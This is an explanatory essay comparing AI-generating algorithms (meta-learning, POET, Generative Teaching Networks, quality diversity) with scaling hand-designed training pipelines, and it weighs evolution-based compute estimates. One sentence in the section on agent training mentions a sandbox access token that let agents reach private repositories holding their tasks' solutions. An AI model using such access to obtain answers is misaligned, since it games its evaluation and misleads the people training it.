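# AI-generating algorithms and the scaling of hand-designed training as routes to general AI

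## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, means roughly a machine that is at least as intelligent as a person and can do the whole range of mental work instead of a single task. People could design the process that creates general AI, choosing the structure of the learning system and the course of its training, and then run that process at very large scale. Alternatively, an algorithm could discover the process, with people supplying little more than the search. Researchers disagree about whether the second route is necessary, or at least faster.

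Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, named the second route in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed work on an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which automatically learns how to produce general AI by searching for the learner, its learning rule and its training environments. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The companies that train the largest models mostly follow a hand-designed pipeline. In such a pipeline, the model learns its own weights, but human researchers choose the architecture, objective, data and sequence of training stages. The strong form of these companies' bet is that scaling up a few such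 pipelines is enough for general AI. Both camps use an argument that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*: general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

### How a frontier model is made

"Hand-designed" is a slightly misleading label, because nobody designs the finished model. A neural network turns input into output through a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, and gradient descent sets those numbers. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and the algorithm moves all the weights a small step the other way:

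θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. People write the rule. Repetition does the rest, several hundred thousand times for a large model.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish only an outline of what surrounds this rule. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It came from the public web, partners' archives, material that experienced professionals wrote for training, and text from earlier GPT models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists similar sources and adds a sentence on later training toward the values in a written constitution. Neither account of training describes the architecture.

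A full breakdown of the work is available only for a somewhat weaker model. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the data, code and intermediate states of six models (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The work on the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, divided as follows.

| Stage | What people chose | What fitting or training settled |
|---|---|---|
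| Architecture | A transformer with 61 layers; in most of them 192 "expert" subnetworks, 8 of which the model selects for each token | Which experts handle which token |
| Optimizer | AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent, and a rule tying the learning rate to model size | The rule's numbers, from small trial runs |
| Data mixture | Sources, filters and three candidate mixtures | A predicted ranking of the three |
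| Pretraining | The objective and 15.1 trillion tokens | All the weights |
| Mid-training | Longer documents and records of AI agents at work | Further changes to the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Five domains, with their tasks, tools and verifiers | Which behavior scores well |
| Merging and fine-tuning | How to combine five specialists, and which gaps to repair | The final weights |

Architecture is the least automated row. The K2 Team gave three of its smaller models the depth and width of an existing family, Qwen3. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers combined the transformer's attention mechanism with Mamba layers, which handle long texts with less computation. Optimizers vary between laboratories too. DeepSeek's engineers trained most of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with Muon and the rest with AdamW. A few months later, for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they changed Muon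 to treat each attention head separately because that worked better.

The choice of data mixture is harder to classify, because people drew up the candidates but a statistical procedure picked the winner. The K2 Team trained 33 small models on each of three mixtures, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to larger models. In the largest trial runs, at 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture richest in worked demonstrations did best, averaging 40.5 on thirteen benchmarks against 36.6 for the mixture richest in web text. Extrapolated to 31 billion parameters, the curves put the web-rich mixture ahead, 57.4 to 55.1. The team chose that mixture and trained only it at full scale, so the reversal remains a prediction.

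Pretraining means training a large model to predict a fixed body of mostly human-made data, here by guessing the next token. K2-Horizon's pretraining data only loosely fits the description "mostly human-made", because about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them, often by rewriting human documents or posing questions about them. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computation. It produces a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers then adapt to many tasks.

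Much of that adaptation now happens through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions or answers. The reward comes from a verifier: whatever scores a candidate answer or design, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a benchmark. K2-Horizon's method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same task many times over, 32 times for web search and 128 for tool use. The verifier scores each attempt, and the algorithm computes an advantage

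Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, with scores 1, 0, 0, 0. The success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and a gradient step then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less so. If every attempt earns the same score there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm throws the group away.

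Agent training applies this method to long sequences of actions. The search specialist, for instance, issues queries, opens pages and submits an answer, which a language model compares with a stored correct one. Someone has to build the environments in which agents act, and the work is fiddly. For example, an access token that the K2 Team put in its sandboxes at first let agents reach the team's private repositories, which contained solutions to the agents' tasks.

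Even the order of stages is a matter of judgment. The K2 Team trained five specialists separately and averaged them into one model, a merge that takes minutes. NVIDIA ran RL across many kinds of environment at once, trained more than ten specialist teachers in parallel, and used them to correct the main model's own attempts token by token.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training into five levels by how much of it people still supply. At L0, every training example carries a human answer or judgment. L1 uses reusable judges built on human criteria, and L2 uses rewards from observable results or from the model's own confidence. At L3, tasks and environments are generated or reorganized during learning, and at L4, rewards, tasks and model all develop together. K2-Horizon's RL is mostly below L3 because the team prepared the tasks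 beforehand. The levels don't cover the design of the learner itself, so an L4 system could still use a transformer and an optimizer that people picked, which would leave it well short of an AI-generating algorithm.

### Evolutionary search and meta-learning

Gradient descent needs a loss that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. Evolutionary search does without one: it varies a population of candidates and keeps some of them by a selection rule. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to adjust all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise εₙ to the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and shifts the original toward the noise that scored well:

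θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Rₙεₙ

with Rₙ the normalized score of copy n, N the number of copies and α the step size. Selection is soft here, since no copy survives whole. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a given set (950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, say), one 3-billion-parameter model rose from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, against 32.5% for the best RL run on the same model. That is one narrow task and fairly small models, but it does dispose of the idea that evolution cannot cope with billions of parameters.

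In meta-learning, an outer learning process improves how an inner process learns. In MAML, a well-known method that Clune describes, the inner loop starts from a set of weights and takes a few gradient steps on a new task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights based on results across many tasks, so that a few steps improve performance more. In biology, evolution is the outer loop and an animal's learning during its life is the inner one. But Clune points out that the outer loop need not be evolutionary, and MAML's uses gradients.

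In this sense, the hand-designed pipeline also has an outer loop, which researchers run. They try two batch sizes, compare the losses, keep the better size and start the next run. Comparing the three data mixtures was one pass through this loop, partly automated. Clune proposed having an algorithm run the loop instead.

### Four ideas that often run together

Arguments about this proposal tend to conflate automated design, open-endedness, evolution and self-improvement, although each can occur without the other three. This is partly because natural evolution produced brains and kept producing novelty, all without an engineer.

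In automated design, an algorithm chooses some part of the learning system that people would otherwise choose. *DARTS* (2018), for example, searches for network architectures. It starts with a weighted blend of all the operations on a fixed menu for each connection in the network. An inner optimization trains the network's ordinary weights, alternating with an outer one that adjusts the blend to lower the loss on held-out data. The search ends by keeping the highest-weighted operation on each connection, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains. Both optimizations use gradients rather than evolution. The search is not open-ended, because the menu is fixed and it stops at one architecture, and the resulting network plays no part in designing another.

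Hughes and colleagues illustrate open-endedness alone with a person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of increasing difficulty. The reader keeps finding surprising articles, and earlier articles make later ones easier to follow, so the sequence is both novel and learnable for that reader until they start forgetting the earlier articles. The example involves no evolution, design of learners or self-improvement. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley framed their 2014 conditions for open-endedness around evolutionary processes, a restriction that Hughes and colleagues drop.

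The Countdown experiment uses evolution alone. Its target is fixed, so the run is not open-ended, however large the population. Once the puzzles are solved, there is nothing further to find. The architecture does not change. The copies' answers are used only to compute a score, and a random number generator produces the variation.

That last point separates it from self-improvement, in which a system's own output becomes the material for raising its later performance. In *STaR* (2022), a language model writes step-by-step solutions to a set of problems. The procedure keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. Where the model failed, the procedure gives it the right answer and asks for a justification. It then trains the model on the results and repeats. This filtering resembles natural selection, but it selects among training examples rather than competing versions of the model. The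 process does not run indefinitely because it works from a given collection of questions and answers, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes explicit. The starting model must also be competent enough, and GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on arithmetic. By this standard, the RL in K2-Horizon is also self-improvement, but only in a modest sense. The term does not imply that a system improves the method by which it improves, which would be a much stronger capability.

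### Possible, necessary, fastest

The debate also mixes three claims about a route that need different evidence: that it can reach general AI, that nothing else can, and that it will do so first.

Clune argues that an algorithm can generate general intelligence because Darwinian evolution already has, starting from simple replicators and producing the human mind. He therefore calls algorithmic generation "the only approach that we are certain can work". This existence proof is hard to fault, but it shows little about whether computers could do the same, since evolution had a whole planet and, as Clune concedes, unfathomable amounts of computation.

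Clune was more guarded about which route would be faster. He thought an AI-GA was more likely to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain and wanted both routes pursued regardless of which was quicker. He did not claim that general AI required an AI-GA. If a hand-designed pipeline produced general AI first, his forecast would be wrong, but that would not show that AI-GAs are impossible.

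Hughes and colleagues do make a necessity claim, but it is about the finished system. They argue that open-endedness is an essential property of superhuman intelligence, a level of ability above the human one. People might design a pipeline by hand that produces an open-ended system, and then the necessity claim and the scaling view would both be right. The conflict comes from their further argument that ever larger datasets alone are unlikely to produce open-endedness. One can accept either argument without the other.

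"Fastest" is also hard to judge, because one route could lead into the other. Suppose a hand-designed pipeline produces a model, the model designs its successors, and one of those is the first general AI. Advocates of scaling could credit the original pipeline, while advocates of AI-GAs could credit the model's design of its successors. Clune wrote of an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch", but a search that begins with a foundation model trained on trillions of words of human writing does not start from scratch in any ordinary sense.

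## What an AI-generating algorithm is

Clune contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual approach, which he thought most machine learning researchers were following in 2019, usually without saying so. In Phase One of the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, roughly one per paper. In Phase Two, some group combines the blocks into a thinking machine. He listed several dozen candidate blocks, from convolution (a way of scanning an image for the same pattern everywhere) to planning algorithms and theory of mind, and called the list "very partial". Many come in several variants, and nobody knows which variants matter or how many blocks are missing.

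Phase Two looked even harder to Clune, and few people discussed it. Fifty blocks that can each be included in a machine or left out allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a block that helps in one combination can hurt in another. The most ambitious combinations he could point to used around six to thirteen blocks. Scientific culture was another obstacle because it rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, while Phase Two might occupy one very large team for years, like the Apollo program.

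Today's frontier pipelines fit this description only in part. The K2 Team combined K2-Horizon's components by hand, which is Phase Two work. But nobody built a planning module or a theory-of-mind module for it, and whatever abilities of that kind it has came from training. Clune wrote that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but that a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would look to him more like an AI-GA. This is too generous to the AI-GA approach, because almost any simple recipe that succeeded could then count as a success for it. It is clearer to classify a system by who chose its architecture, learning rule and tasks. People chose these for K2-Horizon, so it is hand-designed.

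People also choose some of an AI-GA's ingredients. For instance, researchers might supply the kinds of artificial neuron or decide that the search should keep a population of agents. Clune bets that an AI-GA needs fewer such ingredients than the manual approach does, which is one of his reasons for thinking it might be faster. An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended. Someone could give it the goal of passing the Turing test, and it would stop once it succeeded.

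### The three pillars

Clune divided the research into three "pillars", each of which hands a different part of the design to an algorithm.

| Pillar | What the algorithm searches for | Examples of building blocks it should replace |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning architectures | The layers of the network and the connections between them | Convolution, pooling, skip connections |
| Meta-learning the learning algorithms | How the learner changes with experience | Optimizers, planning algorithms, remedies for forgetting |
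| Generating learning environments | Tasks, worlds and rewards, and their order | Hand-made curricula, self-play, staged training |

The assignments are loose. For example, a network might rotate or rescale its input using a special layer, or it might learn to do so because its environment rewards the skill.

Architecture search is the most familiar of the three. An outer loop proposes a network, trains it, scores it and uses the score to propose the next one; DARTS does something similar with gradients. Clune had more ambitious searches in mind. Animal brains consist of many differently wired modules, and he thought designing anything like that by hand would be daunting. The main difficulty is the amount of computation required, since the search has to train candidates to compare them.

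Work on learning algorithms falls into two families. One, which includes MAML, keeps gradient descent as the inner learning rule. The other replaces that rule with a recurrent network, which carries information forward by feeding its activity at one moment back into the next. The outer loop sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. When such a network plays two slot machines with unknown odds, for example, any record of which machine pays better must be stored in its activations. If the outer loop rewards winnings over many such games, it favors weights that make the activations behave like a learning algorithm, so that the network tries both machines and then settles on the better one.

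Clune and his colleagues also let some connections change during a task. In one design, certain neurons raise or lower the learning rate in other parts of the network. This can reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. One such system, ANML, learned to learn a sequence of 600 tasks without forgetting the earlier ones.

Meta-learning spares researchers from designing a learning algorithm, but they still have to design a set of environments in which a good one will emerge. The remaining pillar would automate this too, and Clune considers it the least understood and probably the hardest. Architecture search and meta-learning both start with tasks on which to score a candidate, whereas an environment generator has to create the tasks and put them in a useful order, which depends on what the learner can already do.

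In most earlier work, the algorithm did not change the environment. Researchers in artificial life built virtual worlds by hand and hoped that competition among the inhabitants would make them ever more complex. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its past versions, so its opponent keeps getting stronger. This has worked very well in Go, but the board and rules stay the same, and Clune points out that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

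### What to reward an environment for

To improve environments, an algorithm needs a measure of how good they are. In what Clune calls the target-task approach, people pick a task in advance, and the generator earns reward when learners trained in its environments do well on that task. He thinks this is practical when the learner is already fairly close to being able to do the task.

For general AI, somebody would have to define intelligence and find a way to measure it, and even a perfect test would help little early on. Clune borrows the example of breeding bacteria for higher IQ scores from his long-standing collaborators Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection has no differences to act on. This is called a sparse reward. A deceptive objective is worse, because improving the score leads the search away from the desired solution. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement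 Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune (2023) told an audience at MIT that learning algorithms settled on standing still in the Atari game Pitfall, because almost anything a beginner does there loses points.

Clune prefers the open-ended approach, which has no target task. The algorithm keeps generating new environments along with agents that solve them, and he expects general AI to appear eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments. Nobody has to define intelligence beforehand, since people would recognize it when they saw it. Clune says that how to reward the environment generator without a target is a wide-open question, and that he doesn't have an answer.

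As a starting point, Clune suggests rewarding a new environment if agents from earlier environments learn to do well in it faster than agents starting from scratch, but still have to learn. Requiring faster learning favors environments with something in common, such as the same laws of physics, over arbitrary puzzles. Requiring some learning excludes worlds that are trivial or hopeless. Clune also suggests a bonus for agents that can solve many environments, though he doubts that any of these ideas would simply work.

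The doubt is reasonable because an endless series of slightly bumpier obstacle courses could satisfy both conditions without ever leading to mathematics. The conditions keep each step learnable but do little to determine what the steps lead to. Clune raises a version of this problem when he asks how to keep the generated environments relevant to the real world, and he leaves it open as well.

### Quality diversity

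Some of the methods needed for the open-ended approach already existed in quality diversity, a kind of search that keeps the best solution found in each of many niches instead of one overall winner. At MIT, Clune explained the best-known algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, which he developed with Jean-Baptiste Mouret. Suppose the aim is a fast robot. The designer picks two properties that seem interesting, such as height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The program measures a random robot and stores it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly copies a stored robot, alters the copy slightly, measures it, and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

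The altered robot may belong in a different cell from its parent. For example, a variation on a tall, thin robot may be shorter and heavier, and may replace the champion of the cell for that shape. Researchers call this goal switching. When Clune and his colleagues traced the ancestry of the final champions, they found long, roundabout paths across the grid. The ancestors served as stepping stones, intermediate results that make a later one reachable although they did not look like progress toward it. A search limited to improving tall, thin robots would have discarded most of them.

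The collection can be useful in itself. For a six-legged robot, Clune's group used six properties, the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and MAP-Elites filled the grid with about 13,000 ways of walking in simulation. It even found a way to walk with no leg touching the ground, which the researchers had thought impossible and suspected was a bug. After they damaged the real robot, a second algorithm tried gaits from the collection, and whenever one failed, it ruled out similar gaits too. In the demonstration Clune showed, the robot recovered roughly its original speed after 24 seconds of trials.

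People still chose the robot, the measure of success and the six properties, and the world the robot walked in never changed. To count toward the environment pillar, an algorithm would have to create the niches as well.

### POET, step by step

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm that does this in a very simple world. The agents are small neural networks, each controlling the hips and knees of a two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. A walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

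A handful of numbers describes each course:

| Terrain feature | Value at first appearance | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

POET starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained walker. Every so often it selects courses whose walker scores at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies of them. A copy of the parent course's walker then tries each new course. POET discards the course as too hard if the walker scores below 50, or as too easy if it scores above 300. The upper limit is rather lenient, since a walker that scores 230 may already have solved the course.

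POET then ranks the surviving courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbors among all the courses admitted so far. Starting with the most novel course, it tries every current walker on each one, keeps the best walker and applies the filter again. The population holds up to 20 courses, and when it is full, POET removes the oldest to make room for a new one.

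Meanwhile, each walker trains on its own course. Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES), the noise-averaging method that Qiu and colleagues later applied to language models, but POET could use another RL algorithm instead. At regular intervals, POET also attempts transfers by testing each walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best walker from elsewhere outperforms the one already training on a course, a copy of it takes over that course.

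One transfer produced a better walker than training on flat ground alone. A walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground half-kneeling, which was good enough to move forward. As Rui Wang says in Heaven (2021), *Getting AI to create itself*, "They never learn to stand up because they never need to." At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and started a copy of the kneeling walker on it. The copy kept stumbling at first, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tested it on the flat course, where it beat the kneeling walker and replaced it. After further training there, it reached 349 points. When Wang and colleagues separately trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations with transfers turned off, it reached only 309 and never stood up. Since 309 is far above the 230 needed to count the flat course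 as solved, an ordinary training run would have stopped training on it.

### Was the detour necessary?

Wang and colleagues tested whether ES could have solved POET's harder courses directly by training new walkers from scratch on five of them, with five runs of up to 16,000 steps on each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a staircase of oversized steps and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. POET's walkers had exceeded 230 on all five. As in Pitfall, the reward was deceptive, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. The directly trained walkers typically advanced to an obstacle and stopped there.

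For a fairer comparison with POET, Wang and colleagues built a curriculum for each of a further set of target courses, starting from flat ground and increasing the obstacles step by step toward the target. They graded each target by how many of three conditions it met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often succeeded on targets that met one condition but fell short on those that met two or three. With transfers turned off, POET did no better on the hardest grade, never solving a course that met all three conditions in three runs.

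These comparisons favor POET in two ways. First, the researchers chose the test courses from those POET had already solved, so it could not fail, and they acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. Second, each curriculum run received only as much training as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors. That leaves out the training POET was doing on many other courses at the same time, without knowing which would turn out to be useful. A full run kept 256 processor cores busy for about ten days. The experiments show that a direct path from easy to hard courses can miss solutions that a branching search finds, but they don't show that branching search takes less computing to produce a particular skill.

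The evidence that transfer matters is stronger, although POET overused it at first. About 50% of attempts to replace a resident succeeded. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, suspected that many of these successes were luck, since a walker's score varies from one trial to the next. They required a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after the extra training step. The success rate fell to 22%, but POET still solved equally difficult courses, with about 20% less computation.

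### Where the terrain ran out

The numbers in the terrain table can produce only a limited range of courses. The original POET could widen a gap, but it could not create a door, a swing or a pool of water. For the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start out flat or sloping and can become arbitrarily intricate as mutation adds nodes and connections to the network.

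This created a new difficulty, because there was no longer a short list of numbers for measuring novelty. The solution was to compare courses by how they rank the walkers. Suppose that walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. POET converts the ranks into evenly spaced values from 0.5 down to −0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course with stumps, C comes first, A second and B third, giving (0, −0.5, 0.5). The distance between the courses is

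√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22

A course that looked quite different but left the order unchanged would have a distance of zero. The measure doesn't refer to stumps or gaps, so in principle it could work in other worlds. On the old terrain, it took 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same results.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with direct training and added PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. They picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five POET runs. ES and PPO could solve early courses, but neither solved any of the late ones directly. A curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape also failed on the harder courses.

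The researchers measured progress over a whole run by counting the new courses that POET had both created and eventually solved, excluding those that were too easy or too hard for any of the walkers so far. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations with the old terrain but was still rising at 60,000 with the new terrain. The rise with the new terrain slowed somewhat after 30,000 iterations because harder courses take longer to solve. Wang and colleagues still expected the count to level off eventually, because a walker with a fixed body can physically cross only a limited range of uneven ground.

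POET did not produce a general walker either. When the researchers tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, the walkers mostly did well on their own courses but had limited success on others, even earlier ones, which were usually easier. Someone who wanted a single agent with all these skills would still have to find a way to combine them, which closely resembles Phase Two of the manual approach.

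People designed the walkers' architecture, the training algorithm and the scoring rule in advance, so POET covers only part of one pillar. Clune knew of no attempt to combine all three pillars.

### Environments without preset limits

For the environment pillar, Clune wanted an encoding (the format in which a generator describes an environment) that could express any learning environment. He called such an encoding "Darwin Complete", after "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation. His candidate was a neural network that generates the training data or the world itself.

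Petroski Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, tested the idea mainly on labeled images. A Generative Teaching Network (GTN) turns an input vector and a label, such as "7", into an artificial image. A new learner trains on these images for a few steps and is then tested on real ones. Because every operation is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the GTN's weights by propagating the test error back through the learner's whole training. This is meta-learning in which the outer loop adjusts the training data and leaves the learning rule almost unchanged.

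On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each learner trained for 32 steps on 128 artificial images at a time, or 4,096 in all. It became more accurate than a learner trained for the same number of steps on real digits. Clune says learning was four times faster. He also describes the images as completely unrecognizable, which matches an early version of the method. In the best version, which also learns the order of the images, Petroski Such and colleagues found many of them recognizable as digits, though not realistic. Heaven mentions the top half of a seven and what looked like two merged digits.

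When Petroski Such and colleagues allowed more training steps, real data worked better than the GTN's data. The GTN also needed the real digits during its own training, because they were used to measure the test error. It condensed the most useful information from a human-made dataset into fewer training examples, but added no new subject matter. This target-task approach does not address what to generate when there is no target task.

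By generating training data, GTNs also made architecture search about fifteen times faster. With a trained GTN, the researchers could judge 800 candidate networks for a harder image task after only brief training on artificial images. The search took 0.67 days on one graphics processor, compared with 10 days using real data. The winning networks had nearly the same error rate, 3.84% with the GTN and 3.88% with real data.

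The claim that GTNs are Darwin Complete is theoretical. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so some setting of its weights would generate any given environment, including a three-dimensional world with sound and touch. The only interactive task in the GTN experiments was the simple CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, and even there the GTN supplied examples of correct moves instead of an environment to act in. Clune also warns that GTNs may be too expressive for a search to find the right weights. POET could search its space of courses, but that space was too small to stay interesting.

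Clune suggested pairing GTNs with POET, or confining the generator to a simulator with realistic physics, which would shrink the search and keep the results relevant to the real world. He also proposed giving the generator access to the internet, so that it could build tasks from videos, textbooks and existing benchmarks. That would bring in human-made data on a large scale, and by 2023 he said unsupervised pretraining was probably essential to an AI-GA.

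## Why the self-generating route might be faster, premise by premise

Clune favored AI-GAs on balance but called the two routes "roughly equally promising". He wanted researchers to shift effort toward AI-GAs largely because almost everyone was already on the manual path. He also expected that path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, as hand-made vision software did until 2012. The success of language models since 2019 therefore doesn't refute him. But he never said when the middle term ends, so his forecast is hard to test. The premises behind it are easier to test, and the forecast depends mostly on five of them.

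### Learned parts replace designed ones

Computer vision is Clune's clearest example of learning replacing hand design. Early researchers tried to program vision entirely by hand, with poor results. Later researchers hand-designed only the feature detectors and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. HOG, for example, counts the directions in which brightness changes within each small cell of an image, while SIFT finds distinctive points and describes their surroundings in a form that survives rotation and resizing. Around 2012, researchers had enough data and computing power for neural networks to learn their own features from raw pixels. The learned features worked better, and the same method could find suitable features for each new task. Clune reports the same pattern in speech and translation, and expects it to extend to the design of machine learning systems themselves.

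That last step is the weak one, because although the networks of 2012 replaced human knowledge about images, people had designed the networks and the algorithm that trained them. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason the trend might stop there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) He argues that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture such things as the shapes and colors of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few general principles that people can understand and write down.

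One reader objected that Byrnes had ignored Clune's proposal and recent work on evolving learning rules. In a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, for example, an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard RL method. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only a loss function, which he estimated at no more than 104 bits. People had written the thousands of lines of code around it and had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include known algorithms. So the experiment shows that a search can find a good learning rule in a space that people have prepared, but Clune's proposal requires a search that can find one nobody had in mind.

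Architecture search was Clune's best example of the trend spreading, but it now counts against him. In 2019 he could point out that searched architectures had set records on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks for which experts had spent years optimizing networks by hand. Since then, the transformer, which people designed for translation in 2017, has taken over language and much of computer vision, and developers such as the K2 Team and NVIDIA still choose their architectures largely by hand. A likely reason is that searches of the DARTS type choose from a set of known operations, so they could refine the convolutional networks of the time but had little chance of arriving at a different kind of network. Clune expected search to replace hand design over "years and decades", so seven years are too few to settle the matter.

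### What evolution's success proves

Clune's existence proof from evolution favors AI-GAs only if a computer could repeat the search with a feasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first, made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that if evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers should be able to solve it by whatever method suits them. This gives no reason to prefer an AI-GA. The second is that computers will become fast enough to rerun evolution. Only this argument favors Clune's route, and it depends on how much computation evolution used.

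Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year. They multiplied the world's 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second and a realistic one over a million, and other models fall several orders of magnitude above or below these figures. The whole simulation would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the inputs they list put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶.

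A better-known figure comes from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used several biological comparisons to guess how much computation advanced AI would need. In the most demanding of them, the evolution anchor, training takes as much computation as nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the calculation:

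10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests a slightly lower upper bound, about 1.8 × 10⁴⁰. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay estimates that available computation grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, closing the gap of eighteen orders of magnitude would take about 32 years from 2020.

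Several considerations could change this figure greatly. Sempere objects that it covers the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would also have to compute. One reply is that very simple games, played for an enormously long time, might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the environment would need to be realistic. They expect large savings because evolution was wasteful. Much of it went into matters such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. The savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing among these.

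One way they suggest to make the search more efficient than evolution's is to give the evolving creatures a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests. But Clune rejects selection for intelligence because he expects any measure of it to be sparse and deceptive. An open-ended AI-GA would have to do without such tests or find another way to keep its search narrower than evolution's.

Humanity may also have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. Human existence is therefore weak evidence of how often a rerun of evolution would produce intelligence.

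How serious this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, with almost no need for biological evidence, which some philosophers find suspicious. Under the usual alternatives, the biological record matters more. Animals such as octopuses, crows and elephants are useful evidence because their intelligence evolved along separate lines from a simple, wormlike ancestor, and human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. But Shulman points out, in slides on the same subject, that luck could still have played a part. The step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee to the human level might be very improbable, or the common ancestor might have had an unusually extensible nervous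 system.

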